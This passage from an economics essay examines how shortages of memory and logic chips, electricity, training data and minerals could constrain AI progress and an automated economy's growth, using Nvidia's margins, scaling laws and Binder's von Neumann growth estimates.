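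Memory may stay scarce the longest. Prices for some types of ordinary computer memory rose by over 600 percent in 2025, and analysts expected the shortage to reduce sales of personal computers by 11 percent and of smartphones by 13 percent in 2026. High-bandwidth memory uses three or four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves far fewer wafers for ordinary memory. For decades manufacturers could fit more memory on each wafer, but CNAS reports that this progress has stalled over the past ten years, so growth in supply now depends more on building fabs. The chief executive of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

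Manufacturers could have started building earlier. TSMC and the main memory companies spent less on new equipment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even as demand for AI chips took off. They were wary of repeating what happened in the pandemic. Carmakers cancelled orders, couldn't get chips once sales recovered, and then joined other buyers in ordering more than they needed. Chipmakers expanded to meet this inflated demand and lost money. Repeated cycles like this have cut the number of significant memory producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three today.

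We should expect these cycles when a product earns a quasi-rent and new capacity takes years to build. High prices lead several companies to build fabs at once, and when the fabs open, they push prices down, sometimes below cost. Landlords do not face this risk, because no one can create a glut of good wheat land. The risk also makes shortages last longer, since a company that fears a slump will not build enough to end the current shortage.

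### What Nvidia's profits measure

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI computing capacity, so its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, roughly indicates how much buyers are paying for scarcity. The table comes from Nvidia and, for the earlier years, Nvidia (2025).

| Quarter ending in October | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% |
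| 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% |
| 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |

In the latest quarter, Nvidia spent about $29 billion making products that it sold for nearly $116 billion. Research and other operating expenses cost only another $9 billion. If competition reduced its operating profit from 67 percent of revenue to 20 percent, the same products would sell for about 40 percent of their present price. This would make compute much cheaper without any improvement in technology.

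Part of this profit comes from Nvidia's designs and software rather than from scarcity. Rivals cannot quickly match them, so Nvidia would earn a good margin even with plenty of fab capacity. Its position resembles that of the owner of Malthus's patented cotton machine. Rivals are now building alternatives. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

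Nvidia's margin has stayed close to 75 percent for two years, while its production costs have more than tripled. Higher memory prices explain some of that increase, but most of it must come from making more chips and more powerful ones. Supply has been growing fast, and the profits persist because demand has grown just as fast. This pattern fits a quasi-rent much better than a Ricardian rent.

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the company has revised its pricing because of rising costs. One likely reason for the lower margin is that memory makers and other suppliers are collecting more of the quasi-rent, since the owners of the scarcest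 input can charge the most.

Nvidia has also raised its purchase commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. At the latest quarter's rate of spending, the $390 billion would cover more than three years of production. These commitments move some of the risk of a slump from suppliers to Nvidia, which should make suppliers more willing to build capacity.

### How fast compute is growing

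Growth in computing power for AI has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT, but it is still very fast. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. Epoch AI also estimates that total computing power, including older chips, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

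These figures measure arithmetic operations, but AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also need to move a lot of data in and out of memory. New chips have improved faster at moving data than at arithmetic. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic capacity.

Demand appears to be growing faster still. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens at constant prices grows about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips can produce with a given model grows about 3.4-fold. If the price elasticity of demand were one, the price of that model's tokens would have to almost triple in a year for demand to match supply. The demand estimate is very rough. It relies on totals from Google and on heavy users at a few technology companies, and it does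 not separate large models' tokens from small models' tokens.

Meanwhile, AI of any given quality is getting much cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the price of reaching a given score on tests of reasoning, mathematics and science has fallen 13-fold a year, along with lower estimates of five- to tenfold. Better chips, more efficient models and competition between sellers all contributed.

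| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6× |
| Demand for tokens at constant prices | about 10× |
| AI performance of a given standard that a dollar buys, since 2023 | 5× to 13× |

Chips stay scarce even as AI gets cheaper. CNAS reports that renting an H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022, costs more in 2026 than it did several years earlier, although much better chips are now on sale. The price has risen because better software gets more useful work out of the same chip, so people will pay more for it, just as landlords gained from better farming.

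Even if the number of chips stopped growing, then, the chips in use could do more work each year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms together cut the compute cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. If the cost kept falling fourfold each year, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Farming in Ricardo's time did not improve nearly this fast. But the estimate applies only to work that AI can already do, and users who need the best available model may have to pay for a much larger one.

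New computing capacity cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long, mainly because of the spending this would require rather than limits on factories. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years, a rise of 32 percent a year, so companies must spend 1.9 times as much each year to buy 2.5 times as much computing. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks was 1.4 percent of American GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If it grew 1.9-fold a year, it would reach around 30 percent of GDP within five years, more than Americans save for all purposes.

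Spending on compute has to slow down unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year worldwide, and Epoch AI concludes that building compute any faster would require dramatic changes in the economy. This is the usual limit on accumulating capital, set by the saving rate s in the formula g = sA − d. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that five of the largest builders of data centres would soon invest more than their businesses bring in, but in August it found that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading AI companies.

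### Scarcity made by law

Some buyers cannot legally buy chips at any price. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, then partly relaxed them later that year. The United States and several allies also restrict sales of lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's latest forecast includes no sales of data-centre computing to China.

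About 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and about 10 percent in China, counting the chips China makes for itself. The data centre that Huawei built in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

While fabs are full, controls on finished chips mostly change who gets them, because other customers will buy the chips that China cannot. In March 2026, when uncertainty about the rules held up sales of an older chip to China, Nvidia used the fab capacity to make newer chips for American companies instead. CNAS, which favours strict controls, argues that any chip sold to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. That argument would be much weaker if fabs had spare capacity. Controls on equipment can reduce the world's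 total supply more, since Chinese factories without the best machines make fewer and worse chips.

Export controls on AI chips create a shortage by law, so their closest parallel in Ricardo's time is the Corn Law rather than the shortage of good soil. People find ways around legal shortages, as they do with any other kind. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI compute. Huawei's own chips are another response. How long this shortage lasts depends on politics and on how quickly China can build its own supply chain.

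### What electricity costs and how long it takes to get

According to CNAS, power for data centres was the most common obstacle to building AI capacity in 2024 and 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025 required 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. A later site that Amazon built for Anthropic has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

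Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts AI's power use at tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's peak demand. This is only a few percent of the electricity Americans use, and less than they use for lighting. But if the trend continues, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, compared with the 120 gigawatts that all American industry averaged in 2025.

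Forecasts based on expected construction tend to be lower. In one International Energy Agency scenario described by Our World in Data, data centres of all kinds use 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, and AI accounts for about half of that. The world uses roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, so AI would draw an average of about 50 or 60 gigawatts worldwide. Part of the gap between the forecasts arises because data centres do not draw their full capacity all the time, but most of it comes from disagreement about whether yearly doubling can continue.

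We can judge how much the price of power matters by comparing it with the price of the computing it supports. Renting a gigawatt of AI computing costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. Running constantly, that much computing uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Yearly power bill for one gigawatt | Share of the rental price |
|---|---|---|
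| 5 cents | $0.4 billion | 3–4% |
| 10 cents | $0.9 billion | 7–9% |
| 20 cents | $1.8 billion | 13–18% |

The average American retail price, adjusted for inflation, has stayed between about 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour since 2000. Large industrial customers usually pay much less, so 10 cents is a reasonable middle figure. A calculation from the Amazon site's cost gives a similar result. Epoch AI puts the site's capital cost at $35 billion, or $7 billion a year over five years before interest. Power at 10 cents would add just under $1 billion a year, or 12 percent of the total.

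At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity accounts for 7–9 percent of the cost of AI computing, so doubling its price would raise that cost by less than a tenth. Electricity would have to cost more than a dollar per kilowatt-hour to account for half. However, part of what customers now pay for computing is a quasi-rent on chips. If costs other than electricity fell by half as chips became plentiful, electricity's share would rise to about 13–16 percent, even at the same price. Technical progress in chips does not raise electricity's share in this way, because computing per watt and computing per dollar have improved at about the same rate.

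Delay is a much bigger problem than the price of power. Suppose a company has a gigawatt of chips ready but has to wait a year for a grid connection. It would lose $10 billion or more in rental income. If it could avoid the delay by paying 20 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 10, the extra cost would be $0.9 billion a year, so it could pay the higher price for ten years and still spend less than it would have lost by waiting.

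When AI companies could not connect to the grid soon enough, they installed their own generators, usually gas turbines. xAI opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days this way. But in Memphis, where xAI reportedly ran turbines without pollution controls, nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. If local governments respond by banning such turbines, they could turn a power shortage that money can solve into one created by law.

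Grid connections resemble land in one respect. A site that already has a large connection is worth more than one that needs its own turbines, and its owner can charge for the difference, just as the owner of the best wheat field could. Nobody can copy that site this year, but grid companies can build new lines and substations, so its advantage should shrink over time.

Better use of the existing network would also help. Grid companies build for the few hours a year when demand is highest and have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, by partly shutting down at peak times, the American grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts. The cut is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. This is hard to arrange because companies do not want to interrupt long training runs or leave expensive chips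 idle.

Some evidence suggests that electricity prices are starting to respond. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers blame the regional grid operator's forecasts instead. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that retail prices had tended to be lower in states where demand grew, probably because more customers shared the fixed cost of the network. Many grids had spare capacity in the years studied, so the finding may not hold for much larger increases in demand.

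Ostrovsky thinks American power supply will probably keep up, because companies that can afford the chips can afford the electricity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are less sure. Their *International AI Safety Report* lists energy among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030. American power generation has hardly grown for decades, partly because demand did not grow either. As a result, few companies have recent experience of building so much capacity so fast.

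### Would more investment end the chip shortage?

Those who expect chips to hold AI back for years point to how long supply takes to respond. However much buyers spend in 2026, they can't get chips that year from a fab that opens in 2029. The companies that could build more are few and cautious, and they depend on one another. A new fab needs ASML's machines, and more logic dies need memory to go with them, so ending one shortage may just expose another.

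The case for seeing these shortages as temporary is that the bottleneck keeps moving because people keep removing it. The main constraint was packaging in 2023, power in 2024 and 2025, and logic dies and memory in 2026. A truly fixed factor would have remained the constraint. Manufacturers are increasing investment again, and TSMC plans to build six fabs in Arizona for $165 billion. Genewein and colleagues think AI could keep developing at its recent pace until at least the end of the decade without a major obstacle, though they stress how uncertain this is.

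Both sides could be right, because delays can slow growth without ever stopping it. In the AK model with no wear, output grows at the rate sA. Now suppose new capacity takes T years to open. By the time today's investment produces anything, the economy has grown by a factor of e^(gT), so that investment adds a smaller percentage to it. The growth rate then satisfies

g = sA e^(−gT)

The table gives the solution for several delays, with growth compounded continuously.

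| Growth if capacity opened at once | With a one-year delay | With a three-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 40% | 30% | 21% |
| 100% | 57% | 35% |

A three-year delay hardly affects an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, but it cuts growth of 40 percent almost in half. To reach explosive growth of 30 percent despite the delay, an economy would need machines productive enough to give 74 percent growth without it. The model exaggerates the effect by assuming that all capital takes as long to build as a fab, when developers can build an AI data centre on empty land and have it running in under two years. It also assumes that construction never gets faster, but robots that could build fabs around the clock would shorten the delay and speed up growth.

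Over a year or two, logic dies and high-bandwidth memory behave like land, since a higher price mostly decides who gets them and adds little to supply. Over three to five years, supply can expand a great deal, although the memory shortage could last until about 2030 if manufacturers stay cautious or demand keeps growing as it has. Over a decade or more, chips can be accumulated like any other machine, and their cost per unit of computing falls, whereas Ricardo expected the cost of corn to rise. Lower-precision arithmetic, which helped to reduce the cost of computing, has little further to go, but this would slow the decline rather than reverse it.

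Electricity shortages could hold back particular regions for several years while grid companies build new lines, but companies willing to pay more can often get power sooner by generating their own. In the long run, supply depends on fuel, materials and sites for power stations, and ultimately on how much energy the planet can provide.

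## Could a shortage of data limit AI?

Human-written text is the input to AI training that most resembles land. If recent trends continue, the largest training runs could use up the public supply between 2026 and 2032. In mathematics and programming, developers can use compute to create more training data, because a computer can check the answers. In other fields, new data come from experiments and ordinary work, and the supply may grow no faster than the economy.

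### Diminishing returns in training

A language model learns by predicting text. Training adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token better. The remaining error is called the *loss*. It falls in a regular way as models and training sets grow, and researchers call this regularity a *scaling law*. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated it as

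Loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.82 is error that no model can avoid, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is error from having too small a model, and the third is error from having too little data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with more compute can enlarge the model, use more data, or both.

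The table starts from a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It shows how much of the avoidable loss (the second and third terms) remains as compute increases.

| Compute | Model and data grow equally | Only the model grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | 100% |
| 10× | 66% | 71% |
| 100× | 44% | 58% |
| 1,000× | 29% | 53% |
| 10,000× | 19% | 50% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 48% |

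Returns diminish even when data are plentiful. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss, so halving that loss takes about 50 times as much compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, a 50-fold increase takes about two and a half years.

When the amount of data is fixed, returns to compute diminish much faster, as returns to labour do when more workers farm the same field. Unlimited compute then achieves only as much as a 60-fold increase would if data grew to match. The two avoidable terms have the same form as the general production function for land, with an elasticity of substitution between parameters and data of about 0.74. Trammell and Korinek likewise infer from scaling laws that compute and data are gross complements.

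A model's loss is only a rough guide to what the model is worth. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted.

### How the scaling laws have held up

The first widely used scaling laws led developers to use too little data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, recommended using extra compute mainly to train larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Many developers followed this approach and trained models such as GPT-3 and Gopher on about 300 billion tokens each.

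Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on more than four times as much text, using the same compute. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. One of the paper's three methods implied a ratio of about 70, but Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fitting program that stopped too early. Their corrected estimate is also about 20.

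Later work has mostly supported the rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold up when re-examined, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) still treats Chinchilla as the basic model of initial training. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Chinchilla's predictions get worse the further researchers extrapolate to more compute. The lower rows of the table are therefore illustrations rather than forecasts.

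The ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it ignores the compute needed to run the finished model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers now train small models on far more text than the ratio recommends, because small models take less compute to run. This practice uses up the supply of text sooner.

### When might public text run out?

In the best-known forecast, *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. In a 2024 revision, they moved the date to about 2028, with an 80 percent chance that it would fall between 2026 and 2032. They estimated the usable stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

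The date moved because researchers had learned to get more training data from the same internet. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. Developers could also train models on the same text several times, which raised the estimate another two- to fivefold. Mining companies' known reserves of copper have grown in a similar way.

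More recent estimates are more pessimistic. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that developers could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027. Bengio and colleagues put the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens, and report that training sets are already close to that size. Their figure matches the one Villalobos and colleagues used in 2022, before the latter allowed for better filtering and for training on the same text more than once.

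Even a large error in the estimated size of the stock would change the date it runs out only a little. The largest training sets contained about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, which would bring them to 300 trillion in about four years. A stock twice as large would last less than ten months longer. The date depends more on how developers train their models. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the text would last until 2027 if developers moderately exceeded the recommended ratio of data to parameters, but only until 2025 if they exceeded it by the amount that might maximise profit.

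### How far data resemble land

Demand from AI companies does not lead people to write much more. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the amount of text on the web grows by between 0 and 10 percent a year. Text, like land, varies in quality. They believe that once duplicates are removed, developers can use only 10 to 40 percent of the remaining web text without making their models noticeably worse.

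Unlike land, text can serve any number of users at once. A model can also be trained on the same text more than once, although it learns less each time. Experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that repeating text could help at most as much as having 3 to 15 times as much of it. Villalobos and colleagues assumed a limit of five times, because reaching 15 would waste a great deal of compute.

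Other kinds of data can replace some text. Images, video and audio might increase the public supply tenfold or more, according to Epoch AI. At past rates of growth, a tenfold increase would last about two and a half more years if a model learned as much from a token of video as from a token of text. That seems unlikely, since a video frame contains less meaning than a paragraph. Private messages are another large source, but the law protects many of them and rival companies hold the rest.

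Researchers are also looking for ways to learn more from a fixed body of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that it helps to train several models on the same text and combine their predictions. Training a model on text that an earlier model generated from the same data can help too. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a scaling law that converts reused or derived tokens into an equivalent amount of fresh text. Under that law, more compute keeps lowering the loss, but only towards a floor that depends on the original text.

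Researchers disagree about whether better algorithms can lower that floor fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to train a model of a given quality falls by two-thirds every year. Ho and colleagues argue that most of this progress comes from methods that get more out of each token. If all of it came from such methods, a fixed stock of text would in effect triple every year, which is faster than training sets have been growing. Beren Millidge argues instead that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering. On this view, part of the past improvement will not be repeated, because bad text can be filtered out only once.

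A shortage should encourage inventors to find ways to use less data. AI companies have spent far more on compute than on data, and Villalobos and colleagues expect that to change as data become scarce. They think these efforts will probably succeed, although they cannot predict which method will work.

### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Developers can also train models on *synthetic data*, which AI systems generate. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day. A year of output at that rate would be more than 36 trillion tokens, over three times the size of the largest training sets at the time. But a model that learns only from its own output gets no new information about the world, and it may learn its own mistakes. These errors can accumulate over several generations of models, which researchers call *model collapse*.

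Checking the answers avoids much of this problem. A developer gives the model a programming task and has it write many solutions. A computer runs each one against a set of tests, and training then makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to working programs. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and error. The test results show which of the model's attempts worked, which is information that was not in its training data.

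In this way, a model can generate a great deal of training data from a few human-made problems. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on tens of millions of tokens of checkable problems, and that the model generated trillions of tokens attempting them. On that estimate, the model produced at least tens of thousands of tokens for every token people supplied.

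In these fields data become an accumulable factor, because a company can get more by buying more chips. Each token costs more than web text, since the model has to make many attempts and a computer has to test them. Epoch AI expects synthetic data and other media to provide enough data for training to keep growing until 2030, even if public text runs out. But early evidence suggests that this kind of practice may not give a model abilities far beyond those it gained in initial training. AI companies have also published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly its returns diminish.

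Checking takes far more time and resources in some fields than in others. If a program takes one second to test, a thousand processors can test a million programs in about 17 minutes. A million trials of new wheat varieties would need a million plots and a growing season. AlphaFold could learn to predict the shapes of proteins only because scientists had already spent decades measuring them. Doing the same for other molecules will require new measurements, which take specialist skill and equipment.

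For tasks such as writing a novel or planning a company's strategy, there may be no test, or the result may take years to appear. Developers can have a second AI system judge the answers, but the first can learn only what the second can recognise. Bengio and colleagues say that using separately trained models to check answers in such fields is still largely theoretical.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect fast progress in software, games and mathematics, and slower progress in less self-contained work. AI might even become much better at improving its own algorithms without becoming much more useful to most of the economy.

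### Data that come from work

Much of what people know about their jobs is not on the internet. A plumber learns which repairs fail after a winter, and a factory manager learns which supplier delivers late. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI has improved quickly because researchers found a way to use the vast amount of data that had accumulated on the internet. They argue that further large advances may require companies to record what people learn at work and keep those records up to date.

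Economic activity creates this information as a by-product, so its supply may grow only as fast as output. The next table shows how slow that growth could be. The last column uses the scaling law's exponent on data. Researchers estimated that exponent from text, so the column is only an illustration.

| Growth of output and data per year | Time for data to grow 2.4-fold | Time for the loss from limited data to halve |
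|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 years | 64 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 30% | 3.3 years | 7 years |

At today's growth rates, data from work would take about 30 years to grow as much as training sets used to grow in one year. Supply could increase much faster at first, because employers have never recorded most of what their workers do. Starting to record it would add a large amount of data, but only once, much as opening up the American prairies added farmland.

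A simple equation shows what this implies for growth. Suppose research is fully automated and technology A improves at the rate

g_A = c D^λ A^(−β)

where D is now data from work and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional data speeds up research, and β measures how much harder improvements become as technology advances. If people are still needed in production, output is roughly proportional to A times the number of workers L. If data are proportional to output, then

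g_A = c A^(λ−β) L^λ

Growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, because each improvement generates enough new data to make the next one come faster. When λ is smaller, growth fades unless the number of workers keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate from ordinary research that λ is about a third of β. With that ratio, technology would in the long run grow half as fast as the population, compared with a third as fast before AI took over research. The estimate does not come from data on AI, but it shows that automated research need not cause explosive growth, even with more or faster chips, if it depends on information from the rest of the economy.

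Work data would still limit growth less than land does, because the supply of data grows with output and so has no fixed ceiling. More capable AI could raise output, which would generate more data and make AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can sustain an acceleration by itself only if a 1 percent increase in data eventually leads to a further increase of more than 1 percent. If 1 percent more data made AI half a percent more capable, and AI that was 1 percent more capable raised output by half a percent, the loop would add only a quarter of a percent more data.

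Nobody has measured these effects well, and there are hardly any public figures on how much AI companies spend on data. The available evidence suggests that AI has had little effect on output so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

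## How far could an automated economy grow before minerals, land or energy stopped it?

With today's production methods, an economy run entirely by machines could probably double in size every one to two years, and poorer ores would hardly slow its first few doublings. Energy is the tighter limit. Oil would run short before the economy had quadrupled, and waste heat and limited land would make it very hard to raise energy use on Earth much beyond a hundred times today's level. Energy use would take more than 150 years to reach that level if it grew 3 percent a year, but only about seven if it doubled every year.

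### How fast machines can reproduce themselves

In the AK model, growth depends on how much new capital a unit of capital can produce in a year. Most growth models assume a value for this. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it from the physical inputs each industry needs. The *von Neumann growth rate* is the fastest rate at which an economy's capital can grow if all output goes into making more capital.

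Suppose an economy makes only one good. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and requires 75 cents' worth of equipment, and 6 cents' worth of that equipment wears out each year. That leaves 44 cents for new equipment, so the stock of equipment grows at 0.44/0.75, or 59% a year. With continuous compounding, it doubles in 1.2 years.

A real economy has hundreds of goods that depend on one another, since power stations need steel and steel mills need power. The equation is the same, but with tables of numbers in place of single ones:

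x = Ux + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of every industry's output. The table U gives the materials each industry uses up per dollar of output, D gives the equipment that wears out, and B gives the equipment and buildings it needs. Only one growth rate g allows every industry to have positive output, and no other mix of industries can sustain faster growth. If workers are machines, g is also the rate of profit when all profits are reinvested. Ricardo expected the rate of profit to fall as farmers moved to worse land.

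Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated the rate for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The data come mainly from the government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries bought from the others. Binder added figures on each industry's buildings and equipment, and on the roads and water systems that businesses share.

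The calculation assumes that machines can do all work but that technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017. A robot body costs $30,000. If it works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks. The compute needed to replace a worker comes from an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

The table shows how the growth rate falls as Binder adds realistic costs one at a time. The right-hand columns are for factories that run day and night except during maintenance.

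| Costs included | Growth per year, factories run as now | Doubling time | Growth per year, factories run day and night | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and compute cost money | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction takes time | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
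| People consume about half of net output | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots and compute makes little difference to growth because they are a small part of the capital an economy needs. If both cost ten times as much, growth in the second row would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and the economy would still double in a year and a half. Saving matters more, because growth is roughly proportional to the share of net output that people reinvest. If they reinvested one fifth, the economy would take five or six years to double. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter essay, Binder argues that competing companies and countries would reinvest most of what they produced. But that is a judgement about politics, and the tables contain no evidence for it.

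Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries using coarser data. Without Britain and Ireland, whose figures look unreliable, the results range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, and the United States is at the average of 0.54. The estimate therefore does not depend on anything peculiar to American industry.

These rates describe an economy that has already reorganised for growth. Machinery makes up 17 percent of its output and construction nearly 20 percent, compared with 1 percent and 5 percent in the United States now. In the second part of the series, Binder simulates the transition from today's economy while keeping people's consumption at or above its current level. If the economy reinvests half of its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. Energy is slow to grow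 because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital.

Growth could also be faster than the table suggests. American industry replaced workers with equipment during the twentieth century, and as a result the free-labour growth rate has more than halved since 1947. A steel mill of 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery for each ton of steel. If workers are cheap to build, the old mill is the better design. The third part of the series combines these older methods with cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and removes offices and other things that only people need. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. This is less certain than the original estimate, partly because it relies on comparisons between goods made decades apart.

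### What happens as ores get poorer

As an economy grows, miners have to move to poorer ore, just as Ricardo's farmers had to move to worse land. If ore contains half as much metal, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each ton of metal. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would require mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history.

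Binder estimates that copper mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per ton if the economy doubled, twice as much if it grew fivefold, and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. To test how much depletion affects growth, he raised the capital needed in each kind of mining and recalculated the growth rate. Without depletion, the rate is 0.788 a year.

| Capital needed per unit of output | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | Iron, gold, silver and other ores | Oil and gas | All mining |
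|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 0.786 | 0.779 | 0.730 | 0.695 |
| 5 times | 0.780 | 0.752 | 0.582 | 0.498 |
| 10 times | 0.770 | 0.712 | 0.410 | 0.320 |
| 20 times | 0.751 | 0.643 | 0.233 | 0.166 |

Binder considers a two- to threefold increase realistic for copper, nickel, lead and zinc over the first several doublings, and an increase of about 1.5-fold for iron and other ores. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, and the first four metals account for less than 0.005 of that.

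Ricardo's mechanism applies here, since profit falls as deposits get worse, but it is weak because metal ores are a small part of total costs. In the corn example, subsistence took 60 of the 100 units that a worker produced on the best land, so worse land soon eliminated profit. In the automated economy, mining is only about 1 percent of output. Binder's method overestimates the effect, because it assumes that manufacturers keep using the same metals however expensive they become.

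However, the exercise covers only about a tenfold expansion, which an economy that doubled every year would complete in little more than three years. By then it would need over 5 billion tonnes of copper, roughly as much as geologists think exists in all deposits, including undiscovered ones. In rock containing less than about 0.1 percent copper, the copper atoms are mostly scattered inside ordinary minerals, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

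Manufacturers would have to replace most copper with aluminium before that. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Aluminium makes up 8 percent of the Earth's crust, and iron is nearly as easy to find, so the supply of both depends mainly on the energy available to refine them. Some rarer elements are harder to replace. Powerful neodymium magnets need dysprosium to work at high temperatures. Ferrite magnets do without it, but have only about a tenth of the energy product, a standard measure of a magnet's strength. One reader who commented on the first part of the series calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Electronics firms would have to use much less of both.

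### Oil runs short before metal

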